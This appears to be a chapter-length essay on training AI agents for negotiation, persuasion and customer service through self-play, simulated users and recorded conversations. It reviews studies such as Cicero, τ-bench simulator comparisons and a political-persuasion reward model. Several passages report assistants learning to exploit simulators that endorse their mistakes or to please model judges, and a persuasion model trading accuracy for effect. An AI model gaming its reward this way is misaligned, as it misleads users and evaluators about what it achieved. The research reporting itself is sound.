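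U = u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected payoff of policy π, given what the others do, and λ sets the size of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

where the sum runs over the possible actions a.

In the left-right game, τ is 90% left and 10% right. An agent that always goes left has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, and one that always goes right has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. With λ = 0.5, two agents that always go left get 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 each, while two that always go right get 1 − 1.15 = −0.15. If one of the agents going right switched to left while its partner kept going right, it would get 0 − 0.05 = −0.05, which is better than −0.15, so the penalty gives each agent a reason to leave the wrong convention.

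The result depends on λ. With λ = 0.1, two agents that had settled on right would get 0.77 each, and neither could gain by switching alone, so they might stay there. With a very large λ, they would copy the human 90:10 split and score 0.82 with people. Diplodocus used larger values of λ to predict what the other players would do and a smaller one to choose its own moves. In this example, this means predicting that people will mostly go left and then always going left, which scores 0.9.

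Bakhtin and colleagues found that self-play without a penalty for departing from human play moved away from ways of playing that worked with people, even when it started from a policy that imitated them. Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with the penalty throughout, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI player and six people. The two versions had the highest average scores of anyone who played more than two games.

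### What Cicero learned from people

The full game of Diplomacy also includes private conversations, in which players propose alliances and sometimes lie. In 2022 a team at Meta entered an agent called Cicero in an online league without telling the other players that it was an AI. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* how Cicero kept language and strategy separate.

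Its language model learned from 40,408 human games with almost 13 million messages. The developers labelled each message with the moves it seemed to propose, so that the model could later write messages to fit a given plan. A separate planning system learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. This self-play involved neither conversation nor the language model, because simulating messages would have taken too much computation, so it couldn't change what the model's words meant.

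During a game, the planner predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversation so far, and chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to. The language model turned these moves into a message. Filters then removed many of the messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much to an enemy.

Over 40 games, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. It ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Its developers had played test games with it, but its main training came from recordings and self-play. Cicero is therefore evidence against the claim that AI must practise on real people, in a setting that involves alliances and bargaining.

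Cicero's results are weaker evidence that it had learned to negotiate. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen more games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently beat the people, but mainly through strategy, and it had difficulty with persuasion and deception. Its developers had already noted that it planned its messages around the current turn, without considering how they might affect a relationship later in the game. Like the AI that beat the debaters, which seems to have won by supplying more facts, Cicero had an advantage that did not depend on understanding people well.

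### Can language models teach themselves to bargain?

Modern language models know English and many human conventions before self-play begins, so they might be less likely to go wrong. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used the same game with books, hats and balls, this time with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games with itself, and the researchers trained it further on the conversations with above-average scores. Sixty crowd workers then played a total of 1,175 games with models from different stages of training.

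| What each player tries to maximise | With its copy, before and after | With people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Own points (maximum 10) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Both players' points (maximum 19) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

This time the gains carried over to people. The models' conversations became less diverse, and their cooperative scores with people started to fall before the tenth round, but the models did not develop a language that people couldn't follow.

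The agents mostly learned the basics of playing the game. Before training, GPT-3.5 invented items that were not in the game and submitted invalid proposals. When each side played for its own points, GPT-3.5 reached an agreement with only 13.3% of people before training and 76.5% after. Liao and colleagues found no sign that it had learned negotiating tactics or higher-level strategy.

Training GPT-3.5 on 300 of the human conversations that Lewis's team had collected gave it a score of 4.8 with people, almost the same as the 4.9 from self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play after that training raised the score to 5.7. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 4.3 with a copy of itself without any special training, so more capable models may have less to gain from this kind of practice.

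The researchers also tried a strictly competitive version, in which each player's reward was their own points minus the other's. Self-play made the model better at reaching agreements with itself but not at playing against GPT-4, and in early tests the model regularly failed to reach agreements with people. The theory of zero-sum games might suggest that self-play would work best here, but the theoretical guarantee applies only to a policy that has reached equilibrium, and a few rounds of copying above-average games may not get close to one. Conversation is also useless between perfectly rational players in such a game, because neither has any reason to help the other.

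GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models can attempt much harder games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiations, without the specialised training Cicero needed. Developers could use games like this for practice as well as testing. If models fill all seven seats, however, a high score shows only that a model does well with other models. It may do much worse with people, as did the Hanabi agent, which averaged 20.99 with other agents but 9.15 with people.

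## Can a simulated person stand in for a real one?

A simulated user, unlike a self-play partner, is meant to behave like a person. Lewis and colleagues used an early version, a frozen negotiator, in 2017, and the agent that practised against it did worse with people afterwards. Today's simulators are much larger language models, and several hundred people have helped test how well practice with them carries over to real people.

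### The user as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and its environment determines what situation it faces next. In a conversation, most of the environment is the other person. Let oₜ be the conversation up to the user's latest message and aₜ the assistant's reply. The chance of each possible continuation is then

P(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ)

which depends on how the user reacts. A developer who replaces the person with a simulator replaces P, and the assistant learns whatever earns rewards under the new P.

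*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict in text what an action will lead to, including simulated users. In some structured text games, such models predict the next state with about 99% accuracy. A person's reply is harder to predict because there is rarely a single right answer, and the same person might answer a question today and ignore it tomorrow.

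An assistant can learn bad habits from a simulator that is too predictable. Suppose an assistant helping with a speech must decide whether to ask who the audience is. A speech that suits the audience earns 10 points and one that doesn't earns 4, but asking loses 1 point because it takes up the user's time. If 95% of simulated users mention the audience without being asked, not asking earns an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7 points. Asking earns 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant learns not to ask. If only 40% of real people mention the audience, not asking earns an average of 6.4 points with them, while asking would still earn 9.

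An assistant may also learn to exploit a simulator's faults. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* warns about simulators that agree with an assistant's mistakes. Training can then reward the assistant for getting the simulator's approval, even if it hasn't completed the task.

### Training one assistant against different simulators

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of the same assistant against different simulators, keeping everything else the same. They built four simulators from one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Three role-played a user by following written instructions. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) the fourth on the users' side of 268,636 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This simulator learned to predict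 what users wrote next and when they left.

During training, each simulated user sent up to five messages. Two other language models read the whole conversation and scored it from 0 to 10, and the average score was the assistant's reward. Unlike the assistant, these two models could see a summary of what the user wanted. One training run took about three days and 100,000 simulated conversations.

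Suh and colleagues tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. Each assistant wrote the next reply in each conversation, and a separate group of models marked it against a checklist. The researchers also ran a study with 283 people, who each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there for at least five turns. An assistant's win rate is the share of comparisons it won, counting ties as half a win.

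| Simulator used in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant, WildBench | Win rate over the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing from instructions | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing after a real opening message | 59.9% | Not tested |
| The same, with personalities such as "impatient" | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People did not clearly prefer the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator to the untrained one (win rate 46.5% to 54.9%, 95% confidence interval), but they did prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator (54.3% to 61.8%). It also won 57.3% of direct comparisons with the assistant trained with the basic simulator. Some people described its writing as more personal and natural, though it tended to lose when people wanted something short.

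A 58% win rate is a modest gain, since people still chose the untrained assistant about two times in five. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, where the answer depends less on the user.

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The two assistants scored almost the same with the basic role-playing simulator, at 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. The gap between assistants trained with the two kinds of simulator grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer. A developer who tested an assistant only with the simulator it had trained with would have missed the difference.

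When the researchers moved the best role-playing simulator to newer, larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants were not significantly better. But enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's WildBench win rate over the untrained assistant from 68.4% to 75.0%. The researchers' explanation is that a larger model writes more fluently but not more like a person, whereas fine-tuning gives it human behaviour to imitate, which a larger model can do more closely.

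The assistants were small, with 3 billion parameters in the main experiment, so larger ones might gain less from this kind of practice. The rewards are another weakness, because the role-play-trained assistant probably learned partly how to please the model judges. With the fine-tuned simulator, the judges gave it 72.9 points and the untrained assistant 60.9, yet people had no clear preference between the two. But all the assistants had the same judges, so the judges alone can't explain why one simulator was a better training partner than another.

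Role-playing may still be useful with a different reward. *CollabLLM* (2025) uses simulated conversations to estimate how much each reply will help in the long run, and rewards the assistant for that. In a study with 201 people, this assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Suh and colleagues took their basic role-playing instructions from *CollabLLM* but rewarded whole conversations. The different reward could explain why only *CollabLLM* found a benefit for people, but so could differences in the assistants and tasks.

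### Real customers in place of simulated ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people. It used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. The agent can look up and change records but has to follow company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer in the test's 165 tasks, with three separate groups covering all the tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The people and the models all talked to the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

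The researchers combined six scores, each out of 100, into an index of how closely a simulator resembled people:

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6

The four D scores cover behaviour: communication style, how customers give information, how they ask for or express clarity, and how they react when things go wrong. Each is an average over several measures. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

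200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of messages from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of messages from people. The politeness score is therefore 200 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48.

ECE measures the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people, with tasks grouped into five levels of difficulty. MAE is the average difference between the simulator's and people's ratings of the agent in a survey after the conversation.

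The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the human groups with one another, so even a perfect simulator could not be expected to reach 100.

| Behaviour | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Style: messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information: order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
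| Clarification: messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to problems: messages suggesting another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the order number if available, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight. When the agent found the wrong reservation in another task, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

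The measures rely on word lists and patterns, so they are approximate. The last row counts changes of approach in all messages, including those unrelated to an error by the agent. But the agent's results also suggest that most general-purpose simulators were too easy to deal with. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

Stronger models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, although newer GPT models tended to score higher than older ones. Telling a simulator how people behave didn't solve the problem either. In a 50-task trial, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as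 people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated customers were also poor judges of service. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. τ-bench's own check compares the final records with the expected ones, but people considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful. People may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can't see whether a refund has gone through. Even so, a simulator that talked exactly like a person could teach an agent the wrong thing if the reward came from an unreliable rating or check.

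The 451 participants were pretending to be customers, with no holiday or money at stake. The researchers also discarded conversations that GPT-5 judged poor role-playing. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers accepted, so it may have removed some realistic but awkward customers. Real customers could therefore differ from simulators even more than these participants did.

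*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference when users asked an assistant to help plan trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a skill. It compared 2,124 conversations with people to 1,856 with simulated users. People more often worked through a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The comparison is less controlled than the τ-bench one because the two groups had different sets of tasks and some of the people talked to different assistants.

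Real people can be easier for an agent to deal with than simulated ones. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained agents in simulated conversations that included booking travel, working out what a user wanted and changing a user's opinion. They report that the agents could do better with real users than with simulated ones, and attribute this to the guidance that people naturally offer. The difference may have arisen because several of the simulated users withheld information until the agent asked for it, whereas τ-bench's simulated customers revealed too much. However, the comparison doesn't show how much the training helped, since helpful people might also have improved an untrained agent's results.

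### Why did fine-tuned simulators score so badly?

The two main studies seem to disagree about fine-tuning. Suh and colleagues found that their fine-tuned simulator produced the best assistant. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to simulate users or sound more human, and these scored only 67.2, 62.0, 59.8 and 46.9. The second, UserLM-8B, was trained on users' messages in WildChat, yet Suh and colleagues followed its method when they built their own simulator.

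The tasks were different, which is part of the answer. WildChat users mostly want help with something of their own, such as an essay, and they can say whatever comes to mind. A τ-bench customer must follow detailed instructions about who they are, what they bought and what they will accept. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of a customer. The agent succeeded less often with all four fine-tuned simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to realistic behaviour. Suh and colleagues expected their own simulator to have the same trouble on τ-bench.

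*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a more general trade-off, in which fine-tuned simulators often copy people better than models that only follow instructions but are harder to adapt to a new kind of user or assistant.

The models also differed in size. The four fine-tuned simulators had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were compared with some of the largest models available, whereas Suh and colleagues built all four of their main simulators from the same model. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5 on the index, while HumanLike-7B, a version of it fine-tuned to sound more human, scored 59.8. Fine-tuning on unsuitable data seems to have made it worse at simulating a customer.

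A simulator can resemble people more closely without being more useful for training. Suh and colleagues compared their simulators' messages with real ones in nine ways. Simulators that were closer to people in the length and meaning of their messages, and in when they ended the conversation, generally produced better assistants. Closeness in capitalisation or word length made no clear difference. An index that weights many features equally could therefore rank a more useful simulator below a less useful one.

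More recent work suggests that fine-tuning can succeed at customer service when the training includes it. *MIMESIS* describes a simulator with 9 billion parameters, trained partly on conversations in which users had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator then practised 13 realistic behaviours in customer-support conversations, such as adding new demands or refusing to clarify. It scored higher than leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on Zhou and colleagues' index.

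*MIMESIS* also reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 82.4–84.4% of τ-bench tasks when those three leading models played the customer, but in 63.6% when people did. With simulators built for the purpose, its success rate came within 10.3 percentage points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues found the same 63.6% for the older GPT-5.2. If the human figure in *MIMESIS* came from their study, GPT-5.5 might do better than that with people, and the leading models might be more realistic customers than they appear.

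### Where people are still needed

The assistant that did best in the study by Suh and colleagues had no live interaction while learning from the simulator. But its developers needed WildChat users' messages to build the simulator and 283 participants to judge the result. The study counts against the claim that live practice is necessary, at least for becoming a more helpful writing assistant, but it fits the claim that developers need people to check what a system has learned.

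Simulation replaced most of the human effort that this method would otherwise have needed. Participants in the study took a median of 78 seconds to write a message. At that rate, writing five messages in each of 100,000 conversations would take people more than 10,000 hours, not counting time spent reading replies. The whole human study took less than 200 hours of participants' time, based on the researchers' estimate of 40 minutes each.

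Training on recorded conversations alone might have worked nearly as well as training with a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write single replies at different points in recorded WildChat conversations. On WildBench, it won 49.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator, effectively a tie. WildBench favoured the recording-trained assistant, because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. In full conversations with five different simulators, the simulator-trained assistant scored higher every time, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The human study did not include the assistant trained only on recordings, so it is unclear whether people would notice the difference.

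Developers may need new recordings as their assistants improve. A simulator trained on people's responses to GPT-3.5 has no examples of how they would respond to an assistant that behaves quite differently, and the assistant could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and running it for only a few turns, which gives errors less time to build up. But an assistant trained this way might not learn to ask a question that only becomes useful much later. They also suggest releasing improved assistants, collecting new conversations and retraining the simulator, which would bring back some of the cost of using people.

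One of their results suggests that recorded conversations don't go out of date immediately. They built a second simulator from later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models, and used it only for testing. The assistant trained with the older fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8 with the newer one, about the same as with the older one. The best role-play-trained assistant scored 76.8 with the newer simulator.

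Testing an assistant with several simulators can reveal some bad habits before people use it. *MIMESIS* reports that agents trained with its simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other simulated users. This is evidence that the agents did not merely learn to exploit one simulator, but all nine could misrepresent people in the same way. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then checking the results with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

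A simulated customer for a sales agent would be harder to build than a simulated WildChat user, because many people who receive a sales call want it to end, while people who open a chatbot usually want its help. The simulator would need recordings of customers refusing, hesitating and hanging up, since a simulated customer who was too agreeable could make almost any pitch look good. The opinion-changing task in *UserRL* has a related weakness, because the agent's reward depends on whether a language model changes its stated view, but the same argument might not persuade a person. Transcripts also leave out what happens after the conversation. A simulated student can give the right answer at the end of a lesson, but the recordings used to build it may not show what real students remembered a month later.

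## What can be learned from recorded conversations?

Recordings have an advantage over simulated users because every reply in them came from a real person. Many firms have a large supply, since call centres and support desks routinely store their conversations. But a developer can't go back and try a different remark on the people in a recording.

### Three ways to use a log

A log is a stored set of conversations, ideally with the outcome of each. Suppose a log contains 400 sales calls. The salesperson asked about the customer's budget early in 200 of them, and 20 of those calls ended in a sale. The salesperson asked late in the other 200, and 10 of those ended in a sale.

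One way to use this log is to train a model to imitate the salespeople. A model that copies all 400 calls will ask early half the time. A model that copies only the 30 successful calls will ask early two-thirds of the time, because the salespeople asked early in 20 of them. This is an improvement, but the model will still ask late in a third of its calls.

Developers can instead train a reward model on the outcomes. It would learn to predict a 10% chance of a sale after an early question and 5% after a late one. A sales agent could then draft several replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted chance of a sale, so it would always ask early.

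The third use is offline reinforcement learning, which looks for the choices that lead to the best result over a whole conversation. A question about money might annoy a customer at first but make a sale more likely ten minutes later. Many methods estimate a quantity Q(h, a), the total reward to expect after making remark a at point h in the conversation, if every later choice is the best one available:

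Q(h, a) = E[r + maxₐ′ Q(h′, a′)]

r is the immediate reward, h′ is the conversation after the customer replies, and a′ is the agent's next remark. The log provides examples of everything except the maximum, which is taken over all possible next remarks, including many that rarely appear in the log. Some estimates for these rare remarks will be much too high by chance, and taking the maximum selects those estimates. A policy can therefore favour a remark mainly because the log contains so little evidence about it.

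*Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes this kind of problem for an agent that gathers information by asking questions. At each turn the agent chooses a question and decides whether it has enough information to stop. It learns from a fixed set of conversations led by experts, so it can't find out how a user would have answered a different question. It also has to infer what counts as success from the experts' behaviour.

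### How would the customer have answered?

The system that decided when to quit sales calls largely avoided this difficulty because it never spoke. For an agent that does speak, a standard way to estimate from old recordings how well a new policy would do is to give more weight to the conversations that the new policy would have been more likely to produce.

Let μ be the old policy, which produced the recordings, and π the new one. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of the agent's remarks and the customer's replies. The customer's part is the same under both policies, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other. This leaves the importance weight

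w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ)

where the product runs over the turns, t, and aₜ is the agent's remark after conversation hₜ. Multiplying each recording's outcome by its weight and averaging over all the recordings gives an estimate of the new policy's average outcome.

Suppose the agent has two options at each of ten turns. The old policy chose between them by tossing a coin, and the new policy always takes the first. At each turn the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 if the recording contains the first option and 0 if it contains the second. A recording therefore has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if it matches the new policy at all ten turns, and 0 otherwise. On average, only 1 recording in 1,024 matches, so about 977 out of a million recordings have a nonzero weight.

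For some purposes, 977 recordings are enough. If a tenth of them ended in a sale, the estimated sales rate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. But with twenty turns, only about one in a million recordings would match the new policy throughout. Real conversations would also produce far fewer matches than a coin toss between two options, because a salesperson could say thousands of things. If the old policy had a 1 in 100 chance at each turn of making the remark that the new policy prefers, about one recording in a million would still match after three turns. If the old policy never made that remark, more recordings would not help.

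Developers can reduce the problem by changing less of the policy. If the new policy differs from the old one at only one of the ten turns, they can use half the recordings. They can also group similar remarks, for instance by treating every polite question about budget as the same choice. This gives far more matches, but the estimate is wrong if customers react differently to remarks in the same group.

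### Discounts for reluctant buyers

A second difficulty is mistaking a correlation for a cause, which can happen even with plenty of matching recordings. In the earlier example of discounts, a salesperson might make 1,000 calls, half to keen customers and half to reluctant ones. Of the keen customers, 60% buy at full price. Of the reluctant ones, 10% would buy at full price and 20% would buy with a discount. The salesperson can hear who is reluctant and offers the discount only to them.

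The log then contains 300 sales from 500 calls without a discount and 100 sales from 500 calls with one. A model that only compared the two groups would estimate that the discount cuts sales from 60% to 20%, when it doubles sales among the customers who are offered it. The comparison is confounded because a customer's reluctance affects both whether they are offered a discount and whether they buy.

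Importance weights don't correct the error if the salesperson judged reluctance from tone of voice and the log contains only words. Calculating the weights requires the probability of an offer given everything the salesperson was reacting to, including tone. Labelling each customer as keen or reluctant wouldn't be enough either, because every reluctant customer in this log was offered the discount. If the salesperson had forgotten to offer it to 100 of them, the labelled log would show the discount's benefit, with 10 sales from those 100 calls (10%) and 80 from the other 400 (20%).

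Recordings of an AI may be better than recordings of people in this respect. An AI that communicates by text reacts only to the text and its instructions, and its developers can store both. Researchers can also assign the instructions at random, as they did in the largest study of AI persuasion.

### Training on arguments about politics

That study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with UK adults, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 people, or 76,977 participants if those who took part more than once are counted each time. Each conversation lasted two to ten turns, and the researchers measured its effect the same way they later did in the contest with debaters.

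The researchers used recordings from the first experiment in two of the ways described above. For imitation, they fine-tuned models on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations. They also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. This reward model scored at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. They then tested both methods on new people, using a small and a large version of Llama, a model whose weights Meta has released.

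| Method | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |

Without either method, the Llama models moved opinions by an average of 7.3 points, so the reward model made them about a third more persuasive. It raised the small version's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

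Imitation may have failed because one person's change of mind is weak evidence of a good argument. A conversation can get into the top 9,270 because the person was easy to persuade, and copying the AI's side of that conversation teaches nothing useful. The reward model was also trained on conversations that went badly, so it could learn what to avoid.

The reward model helped leading commercial models much less, adding an average of 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this was because these models' replies were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose between. They also expect that it would have done better choosing between replies written under different instructions.

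The loss of accuracy is unsurprising with a proxy reward, because the reward model predicted only changes of opinion and so didn't penalise false claims that people believed. It didn't necessarily learn that false claims are more persuasive, though. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The reward model did favour replies with more factual claims, adding about one per conversation, and the false claims may have been a side effect of this.

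The most persuasive of the eight written instructions the researchers tried was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinions 2.29 points more than telling a model to be as persuasive as it could. That is about the same as the reward model's gain on Llama, and it required no training. The instruction also reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

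The experiment is evidence that a system can become more persuasive without practising on people itself. The reward model was built from people's conversations with GPT-4o, and it made Llama more persuasive. But the researchers first had to collect tens of thousands of people's reactions specifically for this purpose.

### What novices gained from experts' chats

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a customer support tool used by a large company that sells business software. The company's agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer questions from small American firms in chats that last about 40 minutes.

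The tool's makers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past chats labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by top performers. While an agent is talking to a customer, the tool suggests replies, which the agent can use, edit or ignore.

The researchers had data on 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. Managers introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. On average, the tool increased the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not solve significantly more problems per hour, and their success rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with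 more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

Managers chose who got the tool first, so this was not a randomised experiment. However, the estimates were similar when the researchers used the date an agent's team first got access. A small randomised pilot also gave similar results, though the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the treated agents with everyone else.

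Some of the improvement probably had little to do with handling people, because the tool also linked to technical documents and made agents' English more fluent. But customers' messages became friendlier, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the best ones, as one would expect if the tool was passing on their habits.

Agents who followed the suggestions seem to have learned from them. When the software failed, agents who had used it for a few months and had followed its advice closely from the start still finished chats faster than before they had it, while those who had mostly ignored it did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that an agent who rejects a suggestion never sees how the customer would have reacted to it. Logs have the same basic limitation, because they only record how customers reacted to what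 agents actually said.

Other workplaces may not get the same benefit. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, found that an AI assistant could improve agents' interactions with customers without solving more of the customers' problems. The assistant also disrupted the work of top performers.

### Learning from complaints

Chatbot users often explain what they wanted, which gives more information than a label such as "problem solved". *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined this kind of feedback in WildChat, the ChatGPT conversations used for Suh and colleagues' simulator. It found that 26.5% of users' messages tried an earlier request again with some feedback added, such as asking for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

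The researchers had a small Llama model rewrite each unsatisfactory reply using the feedback in the user's next message, then trained the model to prefer the new reply to the old one. In a second method, the model wrote 64 replies to a request, and a reward model ranked them using a summary of what that user had liked before. Ten people each compared 50 replies from each trained model with the original model's replies. The model trained on rewrites won 72.6% of the comparisons, and the one trained with user summaries won 74.0%.

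These people were judging replies to somebody else's request, so they could only guess what the user wanted. The users' feedback may also have contributed less than these figures suggest. In a test judged by an OpenAI model, the untrained Llama model beat ChatGPT's original replies 32.5% of the time. Training on rewrites that took account of what the user said next raised this to 52.0%. Training on rewrites made without that feedback still raised it to 46.3%, so about 70% of the improvement didn't depend on the feedback.

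Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, so they kept the users' messages from the log and had Llama write new replies in between. The messages also did not quite fit these new replies, because users had written them in response to ChatGPT. A user who asked for more detail was complaining about ChatGPT's reply, and Llama's may already have been detailed enough.

Many of the rewrites were useless for training. Some users asked for harmful things or contradicted their earlier requests. Training on rewrites improved the results by 23.4 points when a reward model filtered out poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. A dataset from 1,268 users also produced better results than one of the same size from 10 users.

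### What recordings leave out

A transcript doesn't include the hesitation before a customer says "yes", or the sarcasm in "great idea". Firms can record sound or video instead, but even these recordings don't always show why people say what they do. A customer who says "I'll think about it" may be short of money or may distrust the salesperson, and the two problems call for different responses. Developers can ask people for their reasons afterwards, as they did for one of the customer-service simulators, though people may not know them or want to give them.

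Recordings also tend to end before the consequences are known. The persuasion reward model was trained on opinions people reported straight after the conversation. A month later, only 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect on those opinions remained, and the replies with the largest immediate effect may not have the most lasting effect. A firm could link each sales call to later cancellations, but the data would always be months old.

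Some conversations are missing from the data because nobody recorded them or because they never took place. A manager may settle a dispute in a corridor, and companies rarely publish their negotiations. Jin and colleagues kept only users who had enough past conversations and had given useful feedback, which excludes anyone who left after one bad answer. The persuasion study's recordings come from paid participants, so training on them gives a model little evidence about how to keep the attention of someone who would rather be doing something else.

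### Can a system surpass the best person in the log?

A system trained on recorded conversations could in principle outperform the people in them by combining their strengths. Suppose one salesperson, Anna, keeps 50% of her customers on the line and sells to 20% of those who stay. Another, Ben, keeps 20% on the line and sells to 50% of those who stay. Each sells to 10% of their customers overall. A system that opened like Anna and closed like Ben might sell to 25%.

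The firm can't confirm this figure from the log, because of confounding. Ben's opening may drive away all but the customers who were already keen, which would make his closing look better than it is. If none of the extra people Anna keeps on the line would buy, the combined policy would still sell to only 10%. The firm would have to try the combined policy on new customers to find out.

There is little evidence that this works in practice. With the reward model, the small Llama model caught up with GPT-4o, whose conversations had supplied the training data, but the commercial models gained less than a point. The support tool raised novices towards the level of the best agents without improving the best agents. The tool may not have reached its limit, because people decided which suggestions to use, and a tool based on GPT-3 would be very weak by current standards. Cicero outplayed most of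 its human opponents in Diplomacy after learning from recorded games, but it had also practised through self-play.

Logs contain only tactics that someone has already tried on a real person. In customer support, the best agents have been a major source of new ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these agents increasingly followed the tool's suggestions, even though doing so slightly reduced the quality of their chats. The tool did not get worse during the study, but the researchers warn that later versions could be less able to solve new problems if top agents stop contributing their own solutions. Jin and colleagues expect that a model would gain far more if it kept learning from its own conversations while in use, because real people would then react to its new replies.

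## What does a deployed system learn from millions of users?

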